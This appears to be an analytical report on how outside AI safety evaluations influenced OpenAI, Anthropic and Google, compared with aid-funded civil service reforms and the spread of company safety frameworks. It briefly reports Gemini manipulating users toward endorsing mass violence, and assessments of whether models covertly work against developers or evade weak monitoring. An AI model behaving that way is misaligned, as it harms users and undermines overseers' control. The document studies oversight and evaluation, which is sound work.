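| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented | Partly addressed | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better ways to draw out the model's full abilities | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 1 | 8 |

OpenAI said it had adopted nine recommendations, probably counting the one that METR considered only partly addressed. It gave METR reasons for not adopting the rest.

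Several of the changes were substantial. METR had paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory instructions, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's earlier model o3 had not beaten the experts. An early version of the test had overstated how well models performed, so OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. It also added laboratory instructions with deliberate errors to the training data, so that the retrained model would have a fair chance to show what it could do.

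OpenAI implemented five of the six recommendations that METR marked as urgent, but only three of the other eleven. OpenAI may have followed METR's priorities, or the urgent items may have been easier to implement. It was also more willing to improve an experiment already under way than to add another, as the table shows. The limit of 14 working days had excluded the most time-consuming ideas before METR wrote its recommendations.

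OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for placing a model in the High category. OpenAI told METR that it used a holistic process. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had registered thresholds internally in advance, but it wouldn't reveal them or how it had chosen them. This request differed from the others because published thresholds would have let outsiders judge OpenAI's decision, whereas better test data only helped OpenAI judge the model.

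METR's work informed a release decision, at least indirectly. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), the company's paper on the experiments, reports that the findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. This doesn't show that METR changed the decision, because OpenAI might well have released the model on the original tests alone.

METR published its account in October, more than two months after the release. OpenAI asked for one material cut, a passage comparing the published paper with an earlier draft, because it treats drafts as confidential. METR's conclusions stayed the same, but the cut removed some of the evidence of how OpenAI had responded.

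### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports explaining why it considers the risk of catastrophe from its models to be low. In February 2026 it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, because the model couldn't replace even an entry-level researcher at the company. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

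METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes serious flaws in Anthropic's employee survey. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "unlikely", defined as anything under 50%, so estimates of 1% and 45% would have been recorded as the same answer. Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

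METR began the review on 6 March, sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and gave Anthropic two finished versions on 27 April. The first version assessed the report as it stood. For the second, METR assumed that Anthropic would correct the report by disclosing the missing answer and adding the word "modest" to the description of the software improvements that employees had been asked to imagine. METR therefore dropped one significant and one minor criticism from the second version.

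METR was still expecting the corrections when it published on 8 May. It promised another review if the revised report differed in important ways, and recommended that readers use the version without the assumed changes. Anthropic had been more forthcoming in March, when METR reviewed its report on whether the same model might sabotage its users or developers. Anthropic gave METR a revised text to assess before METR (2026) published that review.

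The expected corrections in May made the report more accurate, but METR's larger recommendations were for changes to Anthropic's practice. They included a bigger survey with neutral wording and a "very unlikely" option, and regular tracking of measures such as how efficiently new algorithms use computing power. These changes would take more work than correcting the report, and only the next survey could show whether Anthropic had made them.

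METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests rather than Anthropic's evidence. It also relied on the model having been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating dangerous research. The model was already on sale by then, so the review couldn't affect its release.

METR also criticised Anthropic for treating full automation as the only danger. Anthropic's argument didn't cover the case where AI runs all the experiments and people only choose the direction of research, even though that could still speed up progress enormously.

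This criticism later came to look important. On 5 November 2026 METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its main estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In a separate review published the same day, it judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, though Anthropic had received METR's warning on the subject about three months before writing it.

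Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold its own safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. It based this statement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. Given the timing, METR may have hastened the announcement, but Anthropic may have been preparing it anyway.

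METR reviewed the risk from misalignment in October, and its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

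Anthropic gave METR enough access to reach these uncomfortable conclusions and let it publish them. But in the November investigation, Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk, including an analysis of what might slow the acceleration down. The redactions make it harder for other researchers to check whether METR was right.

### Google and the persuasion tests

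FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas. It found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although the model refused the same request when someone made it directly. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on these topics by more than 50 percentage points.

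If this is right, it is a better result than any that can be shown for METR's reviews, because Google would have changed both how a product in use behaves and how it tests the next one. A fall of that size also means Gemini had been complying more than half the time.

The account comes from a charity explaining to its donors why it gave FAR.AI $500,000. The charity doesn't say which versions of Gemini the figures compare, how many conversations they cover, or whether FAR.AI or Google measured the improvement. Those details matter because a developer can train a model to refuse the requests in a known test without making it refuse similar ones. The most convincing check would be for FAR.AI to test the current model on new topics and with new wording.

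Founders Pledge also describes Google as the only major developer that formally tracks manipulation in its safety framework. So FAR.AI's finding reached a company that had already committed to watching for this problem and presumably had staff assigned to it. That would explain a quick response, but it also makes it more likely that Google would have built the tests anyway.

The $500,000 did not pay for the change at Google, which came first. It funds tests that FAR.AI is developing for a group of organisations working with the EU AI Office. If outside funding did contribute to the change, whoever paid for the original research deserves more of the credit.

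### Evaluators who work inside the company

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside their offices, which could remove some of the obstacles described above. Embedded evaluators can ask follow-up questions right away and may find problems that nobody thought to include in the contract. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between the company's understanding of its systems and the evaluator's. It also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine.

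The terms vary widely. The main ones appear below, as the companies and assessors described them or as news outlets reported them.

| Assessor and developer | What the assessor examines | Main limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No approval needed; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
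| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | A narrow review | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That one run, in the first phase | After OpenAI redacts confidential material |
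| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models and documents, for six weeks | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", without much detail | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores for its attempts.)

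METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the broadest. Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News. That may matter more than the laptops, because an employee worried about a safety problem can mention it without first working out whether she is allowed to.

Anthropic is building three tiers of access for outside evaluators. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, evaluators in the middle tier get less information than METR but have similar rights to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access after its current review. Starting a new partner with limited access is a sensible way to build trust, but it gives an evaluator that wants more access a reason to be lenient.

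OpenAI's embedded assessment programme began on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four assessors and sets out rules on staff interviews, conflicts of interest and publication. Depending on the assessment, assessors can see source code, training data and partly trained versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. With this material, they can learn far more than an outsider could by testing the finished product.

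The access OpenAI gives outside assessors is still much less than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he pledged access like an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, according to an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee not on the approved list approaches Apollo, its researchers have to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would deter most people with a serious complaint about their employer.

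OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

Apollo's agreement contains some useful protections. OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but it has agreed not to hide data merely because it looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can say so. thezvi objects that none of the four projects covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That is probably a bigger gap than the missing Slack access for a reader who wants assurance about the company as well as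 its models.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers the first six weeks of the work, in which Transluce staff examine how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception. The two organisations also intend to run a follow-on study of about eight weeks in early 2027, and OpenAI plans to include information on how test results inform release decisions. If that goes ahead, an outsider could see how findings are linked to releases, which almost no public case has shown so far.

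### The dismissals at OpenAI

Whether formal access works in practice also depends on whether employees feel safe using it. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the same week that David Robinson, who had led the writing of its safety reports, resigned in protest. All three researchers had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated it.

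According to thezvi, the stated reason for the dismissals was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. It is hard to judge from public evidence whether the dismissals were justified. A company has to be able to discipline people who leak secrets, and some disclosures are improper even when made as part of an outside safety project.

The researchers later accused OpenAI of retreating from Altman's promise. Mikita Balesni wrote that in his last week he watched outside auditors haggle over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised them much more, and nobody had a good answer. OpenAI defended the assessment programme in a statement to NPR, but the parts NPR quoted didn't address the dismissals.

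Whatever the reason, the dismissals removed people who knew the evaluators, understood their findings and could explain them to colleagues. Other employees may have concluded that talking to outsiders is risky. A grant to an evaluator can't replace a contact inside the company, and an evaluator who has lost one may need months to find another.

### A board seat for $30 million

A funder can also try to influence a developer by paying it directly. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, agreed to give OpenAI $30 million over three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit research laboratory. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board.

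Open Philanthropy said at the time that it made the grant mainly for the partnership with OpenAI, and in particular for the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. The research the money paid for was a secondary benefit. So the fair way to judge the grant is by what the board seat achieved.

Karnofsky kept his board seat until 2021, after the payments had ended. He could question senior staff and vote on the company's direction, which no evaluator can do even now. But directors' discussions are confidential, and it is hard to identify a test that OpenAI adopted or a model that it held back because of him. OpenAI did safety research in those years, but it had set out to do so before the grant. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also already advising Open Philanthropy, so Open Philanthropy had some influence before it paid anything.

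The money itself soon gave the funder little leverage. OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that year, more than 30 times the grant. A funder who provides a large part of a small laboratory's budget can threaten to withdraw, but losing $10 million a year would have made little difference to OpenAI after Microsoft's investment.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The directors included Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee who had joined the board in 2021. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board. She didn't hold her seat on Open Philanthropy's behalf, so this wasn't a direct test of the grant. But it suggests that a safety-minded director can do little against the combined wishes of a company's staff and investors, even when the board has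 the formal power to act.

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant may have had effects that outsiders cannot see. A few well-timed questions from a director could have justified the expense. But this kind of influence leaves almost no public record, so the grant is a poor model for a funder that wants to learn whether its money made a difference.

### What helps a finding to change something

Findings seem to have the most effect when they reach someone whose job is to deal with them. METR's recommendations on gpt-oss went to the researchers running the experiments and to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. During the review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR's team shared a Slack channel with company staff, who could answer questions and correct errors. Korbak had a similar role in the Hugging Face investigation until OpenAI dismissed him.

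Staff at an AI developer need time to act on an outside evaluation. OpenAI's researchers could rerun tests and build new training data because the company had set aside time for outside suggestions.

Research on the wider industry supports this, though only in general terms. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Responsible AI covers fairness and privacy as well as safety. The review found that awareness had grown and that companies had made responsible AI work more professional and routine, but practitioners often still lacked the training, expertise and organisational support to do it well. Companies had also adopted more toolkits and guidelines, but these often didn't fit the product or stage of development.

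Most of this evidence is what employees told researchers. In their review, Deng and colleagues counted 106 studies that used interviews but only two that ran controlled experiments. The review is therefore good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it can't show how much more often a company acts on a finding when the finding has a named owner. Probably few of the people in these studies had worked on tests for catastrophic risk at the leading developers.

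Developers respond more to an outside finding when they still have a decision to make. OpenAI was deciding whether to release gpt-oss when METR's recommendations arrived, and it changed its experiments within weeks. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports concerned models already in use, and Anthropic's clearest responses were corrections to the reports' text. With so few cases, other differences between the companies could explain the contrast. The gpt-oss review was also limited from the start to suggestions OpenAI could carry out quickly.

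Even with a clear recipient, time and a pending release, METR didn't get everything it wanted from the gpt-oss review. OpenAI left out eight recommendations and kept its danger thresholds secret. Good internal arrangements probably help most with technical improvements that the company is happy to make. They help much less with requests that would let outsiders hold the company to a standard, which may require a legal duty or public pressure.

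Before paying for an evaluation, a funder could ask the developer who will receive the findings, how many days of engineering time that person can assign, and which pending decision depends on the result. The funder could also set aside part of the grant for a retest and ask the developer to agree to it at the start, when the developer has less reason to refuse than after a bad result.

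## What aid-funded government reforms changed on paper and in practice

A funder who asks a developer for a named recipient, engineering time and a retest may well get all three promises in writing, but the developer may not change how it works. Aid donors have paid poorer governments for decades to reform their ministries, schools and budgets, and many of those governments passed the new law or opened the new office but kept working much as before.

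### How donor and recipient can both report success

*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2013) calls this *isomorphic mimicry*: copying the outward form of a capable organisation without gaining its ability to perform. A cook who fills in the restaurant's temperature chart from memory is doing the same thing.

Mimicry lasts because it gives donors and governments something to report. Suppose a donor grants a finance ministry $10 million to improve its budgeting. The donor's staff must show results within three years, and the ministry wants a second grant. Passing a new budget law helps both. Getting money to rural clinics on time takes longer and is harder to measure, so neither has much reason to check whether it happens. *Escaping Capability Traps Through Problem Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2012) calls this a *capability trap*.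 The government keeps receiving money and approval without performing better, which weakens the pressure to improve, and its abilities can stagnate or decline for years.

Donors can also harm a weak organisation by expecting too much of it too soon, which Pritchett and colleagues call *premature load bearing*. For example, one study looked at budget reform in eight countries after civil wars. Seven tried to introduce budgets covering several years, often while officials were still struggling to produce a credible budget for one. Only one of the seven succeeded, and the attempts tied up staff and money needed for the annual budget. Krause (2013) cites the study in *Of institutions and butterflies*, a paper for the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank.

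The slow pace at which states improve is part of the evidence for the theory. Pritchett and colleagues estimated that Haiti or Liberia would need many decades to reach even India's moderate level of capability, and millennia to reach Singapore's. The estimate makes it very unlikely that a three-year project could transform a government, even though nobody can forecast progress over thousands of years. But war and poverty would also cause slow progress, so it doesn't prove mimicry. The similarity of the reforms is more direct evidence. Andrews surveyed budget reforms by 31 African governments and found that most were pursuing reforms such as multi-year spending plans, performance budgeting and top-down budgeting, often all at once. Rich countries budget in quite different ways from one another, so it is hard to believe that most of these governments needed the same package.

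Krause accepts that donors shouldn't press one model on everybody, but argues that good institutions often begin as copies. In the late nineteenth century Japan copied its postal system from Britain, its police from France and its army from Prussia, and then adapted them. Swedish officials reformed their budget process in the 1990s partly because an index of formal budget rules put them in the same group as Italy. Krause picked these cases because they turned out well, so we can't infer from them how often copying works, but they are a good reason not to dismiss a new policy merely because it was borrowed.

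Krause thinks the effect of copying a policy depends mainly on whether the government can adapt it. A capable government that writes a poverty strategy only to get cheaper loans does itself little harm. The danger is greatest when a government is too fragmented to act for itself and foreign advisers plan and run its reforms, which he calls *institutional ventriloquism*. Each office then aligns itself with whoever is paying, which fragments the government further. So in its first year, a copied policy is weak evidence for or against a real change in practice. Whether staff later adapt it to their own work is better evidence.

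### 131 civil service reforms in six African countries

*Reform as Process* (Williams, 2026) offers the broadest evidence on what such reforms achieve. It covers Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia over about three decades. According to the Ford School's *Why civil service reform fails* (2026), Williams began the study in 2014, when the new head of Ghana's civil service asked him how to improve a civil service and he could point to little data.

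Williams combined official documents, academic studies and interviews. For Ghana and Zambia alone, *Civil Service Reform and Performance Management in Ghana and Zambia Since 1990* (Williams and Yecalo-Tecle, 2019) draws on 177 government and donor reports, 113 academic studies and interviews with 27 people who had designed or run reforms. Williams and Yecalo-Tecle also interviewed about 30 ordinary civil servants to check whether the changes reformers described had reached them.

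In the chapter *What Does Reform Look Like?*, Williams counts 131 reforms. Each country started a new one every 1.3 years on average, and most often had four under way at once. He judges each reform against its own goals but declines to give scores, because some goals were far more ambitious than others. No reform achieved all its goals, though almost all achieved some.

The lack of complete successes reflects how people write reform plans as well as how governments change. Reformers had to promise a great deal to get their plans approved, so even a useful reform was likely to fall short. Anand Rajaram, a former World Bank manager for public sector work in Africa, told Williams that it would be fine if a project achieved half of what it promised.

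One example is Zambia's Public Service Capacity Building Programme, which Williams considers neither remarkably successful nor remarkably unsuccessful. It was planned to cost $45 million, of which the World Bank was to lend $28 million, other donors were to provide $16 million, and Zambia was to provide $1 million.

| Part of the programme | On paper | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Staff appraisal | Pay and promotion would depend on annual appraisals | No rewards or sanctions followed, and many staff skipped the appraisal |
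| Contracts for the heads of ministries | Renewal would depend on meeting targets | The heads got three-year contracts but no meaningful targets |
| Fund for quick improvements | Ministries would propose ways to improve services | 15 of 38 projects had a visible effect on services; many applications were for items such as cars and computers |
| Front-line staffing | The government approved more posts | It often withheld the money to fill them |

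The programme ended in 2005, after the first of three planned phases.

Linking rewards to individual performance was the most common kind of reform, with 34 attempts across the six countries. Williams found that none of them produced a lasting system that rewarded good work and penalised bad. Two attempts, in Kenya and South Africa, paid different bonuses for different results, but only for a few years, and neither penalised poor performance.

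Managers usually knew who their good workers were but struggled to prove it, because nobody can specify most of a civil servant's work a year in advance. One Kenyan public servant estimated that 90% of his work lay outside his formal targets. A manager who gave a low mark on such a partial record risked a complaint, a demoralised team or even a lawsuit, while most of the benefit went to the rest of the service. So managers gave nearly everyone the same mark. Where rewards were larger, staff looked for easier targets. Rich countries have similar trouble. According to a 2016 report that Williams cites, 99.7% of US federal civil servants received favourable ratings.

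Williams identifies two reasons for failure across the reforms. Reformers relied too much on formal rules and structures, which can make officials fill in forms but can't make them use good judgement or give honest feedback. Reformers also treated reform as a one-off project, often with its own budget, staff and end date. Civil servants had seen earlier projects fade and expected the latest one to fade too, so they had little reason to change how they worked.

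South Africa's government tried to avoid rewarding mere compliance in its annual audits of departments by reserving the top mark for those that used a management process to improve their work. But it also published the results and gave awards, and departments learned to focus on their scores. The audits ran for only about five years.

Reforms succeeded when staff had opportunities to discuss performance and were motivated to act on those discussions. Even appraisal systems that never paid a bonus sometimes helped, because staff sat down with their supervisors and learned what their colleagues needed from them. Leaders motivated staff by convincing them that the discussions would lead to action. The evidence for these benefits is mostly what civil servants told Williams, so it explains how a reform could help but doesn't measure how much public services improved.

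Outside funders deserve only part of the blame for the failures. Only 31 of the 131 reforms were donors' own projects, although donors gave money or advice to many of the others. In the decades after independence, Kenya's government set up several reform commissions with little foreign influence, and it carried out their proposals no better than the later reforms that donors shaped.

Funders can still make matters worse. According to Rajaram, World Bank staff won recognition for getting the Board to approve a project, and the Bank gave much less support to the people who then had to carry it out. That encourages staff to write ambitious plans and move on. Williams warns that funders and advocacy groups can, without meaning to, strengthen the habit of treating reform as a project.

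GSDRC's *Why civil service reforms fail* summarises a working paper that lists a limited role for donors among three conditions for successful reform. Ghana's experience suggests that who designs the reform may matter more than who pays. Ghana's civil service leaders turned down a World Bank offer focused on cutting costs and designed their own reform, and British aid covered almost all of its cost from 1994 to 2001. The leaders ran an improvement fund much like Zambia's, but they approved only one of the first five applications and then held workshops to help ministries write better ones. Most people involved thought well of the programme, but one review found little overall improvement in performance.

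### School inspections in Madhya Pradesh

Williams couldn't observe what would have happened without each reform. Muralidharan and Singh (2020) had a better basis for comparison in *Improving Public Sector Management at Scale?* because the government of Madhya Pradesh, a large and relatively poor Indian state, let them choose at random which schools would take part in its main education reform.

The state had asked Britain's aid department for help, and the department hired Ark, an education charity. Ark and the state government adapted England's school inspection system to local conditions and tested it for two academic years in 100 schools. An inspector and a local official would rate each school in seven areas, including teaching and management. The school would then get an improvement plan that named the person responsible for each action, and the official would return every three months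 to check progress.

The experiment covered 1,774 treated schools and 3,661 control schools. Inspectors assessed 93% of the treated schools. They don't seem to have been lenient, since they rated 91% as below the expected standard. The ratings helped predict later test scores and teacher absence, even after accounting for earlier test scores.

But almost nothing changed in the schools. The researchers made unannounced visits to about 300 of them and found roughly a third of teachers absent in treated and control schools alike. Officials visited the treated schools no more often than the others. Pupils in treated schools did no better in the researchers' own maths and Hindi tests 18 months after the programme began. The sample was large enough to rule out all but a small improvement.

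By the time Muralidharan and Singh presented these results, the state had planned to extend the programme to about 25,000 schools. The national government adopted a similar programme, which had reached more than 600,000 schools by 2020. The researchers also compared schools in the state's larger rollout with similar schools outside it, and again found no effect on learning.

Officials could see the assessments and improvement plans on an online portal, and by that measure the programme was doing very well. But a school produced the same records whether or not its teachers changed anything. Completion figures could have shown officials that the programme had never started, but not that it had effectively stopped once schools uploaded their plans, as seems to have happened. Teachers and supervisors told the researchers that they saw the programme mainly as data collection.

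The designers chose not to change incentives or accountability because they wanted teachers to see the assessments as help. As a result, schools faced no new penalty for ignoring their plans, and officials faced none for skipping follow-up visits. Muralidharan and Singh suspect that this was a key reason for the failure. They point out that school ratings improved results in the US and the UK when weak schools faced possible sanctions. They didn't test a version of the programme with sanctions, so this explanation is a conjecture.

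It is also hard to reconcile with Williams's finding that governments hardly ever manage to deliver rewards and penalties. Both may be right. Bonuses tied to a formula are very hard to sustain, but staff still need some reason to act on an assessment, and a superior who comes back to ask what has changed may be enough. The experiment gives reason not to rely on discussion alone. The designers of the Madhya Pradesh programme wanted schools to reflect on their own performance, but in most places this became a matter of completing paperwork.

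### Starting from a local problem

Andrews and colleagues proposed *problem-driven iterative adaptation* as a way out of the capability trap. It starts with a problem that local staff have identified, such as clinics running out of malaria tablets every March, instead of a solution that has worked abroad. Senior officials allow the staff to experiment, even if this means departing from normal practice. The staff then try something small, perhaps letting clinics order by phone, check within weeks whether stocks have improved, and adjust. Throughout, they involve everyone whose cooperation they need, from warehouse managers to the finance ministry, so that the change doesn't depend on a few outside experts.

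This is sensible advice, but there is little evidence that it works better than ordinary reform. The 2012 paper presents the method as a proposal. GSDRC, a research service on governance and aid, cites experts who think reform has worked best when it began by identifying a problem, but one of them is Andrews himself.

Kenya's Rapid Results Initiatives may be the closest thing to a success among Williams's cases. A central team worked with each ministry to design short projects that would fix a particular process. The ministries paid most of the direct costs, and the government kept using the approach through several waves of reform. Its continued use shows that officials found it worth keeping, but not how much it improved services.

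Two other cases suggest that local choice and repeated revision, which are both parts of the method, achieve little if nobody checks the outcome and acts on it. Zambia's improvement fund let ministries identify their own needs, and many asked for vehicles. In Madhya Pradesh, officials revised and expanded the school programme for more than five years without improving learning. Neither government followed the full method, so these cases don't refute it.

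Williams similarly recommends making better use of existing rules before writing new ones, starting with small changes in daily work, and letting teams throughout the organisation lead them. He bases this advice on past reforms, so it too needs testing on new ones.

### What lasted after the donors left

In its reports on a later Zambian programme, the World Bank recorded that eight ministries had adopted and institutionalised service charters, which tell the public what service to expect and how quickly. It cited the Ministry of Lands as a success. A senior official who had helped to introduce the charters told Williams that they usually worked for a year or two and then faded, citing the same ministry as an example. Both accounts may be accurate for the time they describe. A funder would learn more from visiting two years after the last payment than from a report written as funding ends.

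The mobile education laboratories were reportedly the only innovation paid for by Zambia's improvement fund that continued after the funding ended. Across the six countries, most new offices meant to make public services easier to use showed early promise but fell into disuse once the donor's project ended or the politician who had launched them moved on.

Nigeria's SERVICOM, an agency that reviews how well public bodies serve their users, survived in a different form. President Olusegun Obasanjo created it, and British aid provided much of its money. He left office in 2007, and the British funding ended in 2009. For about six years the agency struggled to keep its staff and continue its core work. It eventually raised money from the government and other donors, and shifted its reviews towards hospitals and universities, which had less power to resist than ministries. It also started a weekly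 radio programme where listeners could complain about public services. It never regained its earlier political importance, but it kept doing some of the work donors had originally paid for.

Kenya's Huduma Centres, where people can use many government services in one place, have done better. On paper they looked much like the centres that failed elsewhere, so Williams attributes the difference to steady improvements in the services and to regular monitoring and feedback.

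In the podcast *Why civil service reform fails (and what actually works)* (Phillips and Williams, 2026), Williams compares improvement to physical fitness, which doesn't last if a person stops training after reaching a target. Donors are badly placed to fund continuous effort because their funding is volatile and often short-term, as GSDRC notes. The cases above suggest that a reform is more likely to last if the organisation can fund it itself and the public would notice if it stopped. There are too few cases to establish this, and none involved a sudden withdrawal of aid across a whole country, which many recipients faced when the US cut foreign aid in 2025.

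### What carries over to AI developers and regulators

AI assurance carries almost the same risk of mistaking completed paperwork for better performance. The Madhya Pradesh school reform is a useful warning because its assessments were accurate and the schools still didn't change.

The unannounced visits are also worth copying. With the agreement of a developer's leadership, an evaluator could plant a harmless weakness in a monitoring system and see whether the responsible staff find and fix it. This would reveal more about daily practice than another document on how the monitoring is meant to work.

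AI developers' wealth makes them very different from the governments in these studies. Zambia's government needed donors' money, so donors had influence over it and officials had a reason to copy whatever form the donors liked. A grant doesn't give a funder that kind of influence over a rich developer, as the case of Open Philanthropy and OpenAI suggests. A developer might still adopt a safety procedure for show, but it would be trying to impress customers, investors and lawmakers.

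The leading developers also don't seem to be in a capability trap. Their engineers are more likely to lack time and authority than skill, so training wouldn't help much.

Regulators are closer to the aid case than developers are. If a government with three technical specialists copied the most demanding AI rules it could find and promised to enforce them all within a year, that would be a clear example of premature load bearing. Outside experts could help, but if they wrote the regulator's tests, ran them and interpreted the results, the arrangement would be close to what Krause calls ventriloquism. The regulator could start more modestly by having its own staff learn to check one kind of claim well, such as whether a developer ran the tests it described.

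A shortage of technical skill also limits what staff can achieve through discussion. Many of the civil servants Williams interviewed knew how to do their jobs better but needed the opportunity and encouragement to do so. The same may be true of safety engineers at a developer, who could benefit from regular meetings to discuss findings that nobody has acted on. But a regulator's staff can't learn to test a frontier model just by talking to one another.

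Because AI develops quickly, a test of AI models may be useless after a year, whereas a ministry can use the same appraisal form for ten. If a developer is still running the same test three years after a grant ended, that may be a sign of decay. To judge whether a practice has lasted, funders should check whether the organisation keeps replacing its tests, using its own staff and budget.

Frequent model releases make small experiments easier, because a team can try a new checking procedure on one release and improve it for the next. But they make slow evaluations less useful. Muralidharan and Singh tested pupils 18 months after the school programme began, and in that time a developer might replace both the model and the procedure that a funder wanted to study.

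## The spread of company safety frameworks and what they changed

Safety frameworks have probably spread further than any other idea from a donor-funded safety group. A small nonprofit proposed them, and within about three years twelve companies had published one and California had made them a legal requirement. Anthropic logs every change to its policy, so outsiders can see what it did when the policy became difficult to comply with.

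### From one proposal to twelve policies

METR, then called ARC Evals and part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* on 26 September 2023. Under an RSP, a developer states in advance what level of dangerous capabilities its current protections can handle, tests its models as it develops them, and pauses if they exceed that level before its protections improve. METR hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI and to people who thought it too early to worry, because development would stop only if tests found a danger.

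Anthropic had published the first such policy a week earlier. But METR had already been consulting several parties, and it pointed readers to statements on responsible scaling by Anthropic, a British cabinet minister and a California state senator. The idea therefore seems to have spread through conversations before anyone published it. *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023), a forum page from that October, credits ARC Evals with proposing the idea and Anthropic with putting a version of it into practice.

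OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty companies had not yet published theirs.

METR's influence on the form of these policies is fairly clear. Nine of the twelve use capability thresholds, and the dangers they cite most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Companies working independently would probably have produced more varied policies.

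It is much less clear that METR caused companies to adopt a policy at all. Anthropic (2026) credits its own example with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind. More than half of the twelve policies appeared in 2025, after the Seoul promise and while governments were writing rules, so governments probably explain much of the later spread. METR may have brought the first policies forward by some months and given later ones a structure to copy. The $17 million from the Audacious Project can't explain this influence, because METR announced that money a year after it published the idea. ARC Evals' funders in 2023 paid for that work, probably with much less money.

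### What a framework contains

OpenAI's rules on biological weapons base the required safeguards on what a model can do. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before deploying the model. At the "Critical" threshold, where a model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

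Safeguards include security for the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy) and filters that block dangerous answers. METR counted how many policies contain each element.

| Element | Policies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Plans for oversight of the policy | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
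| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

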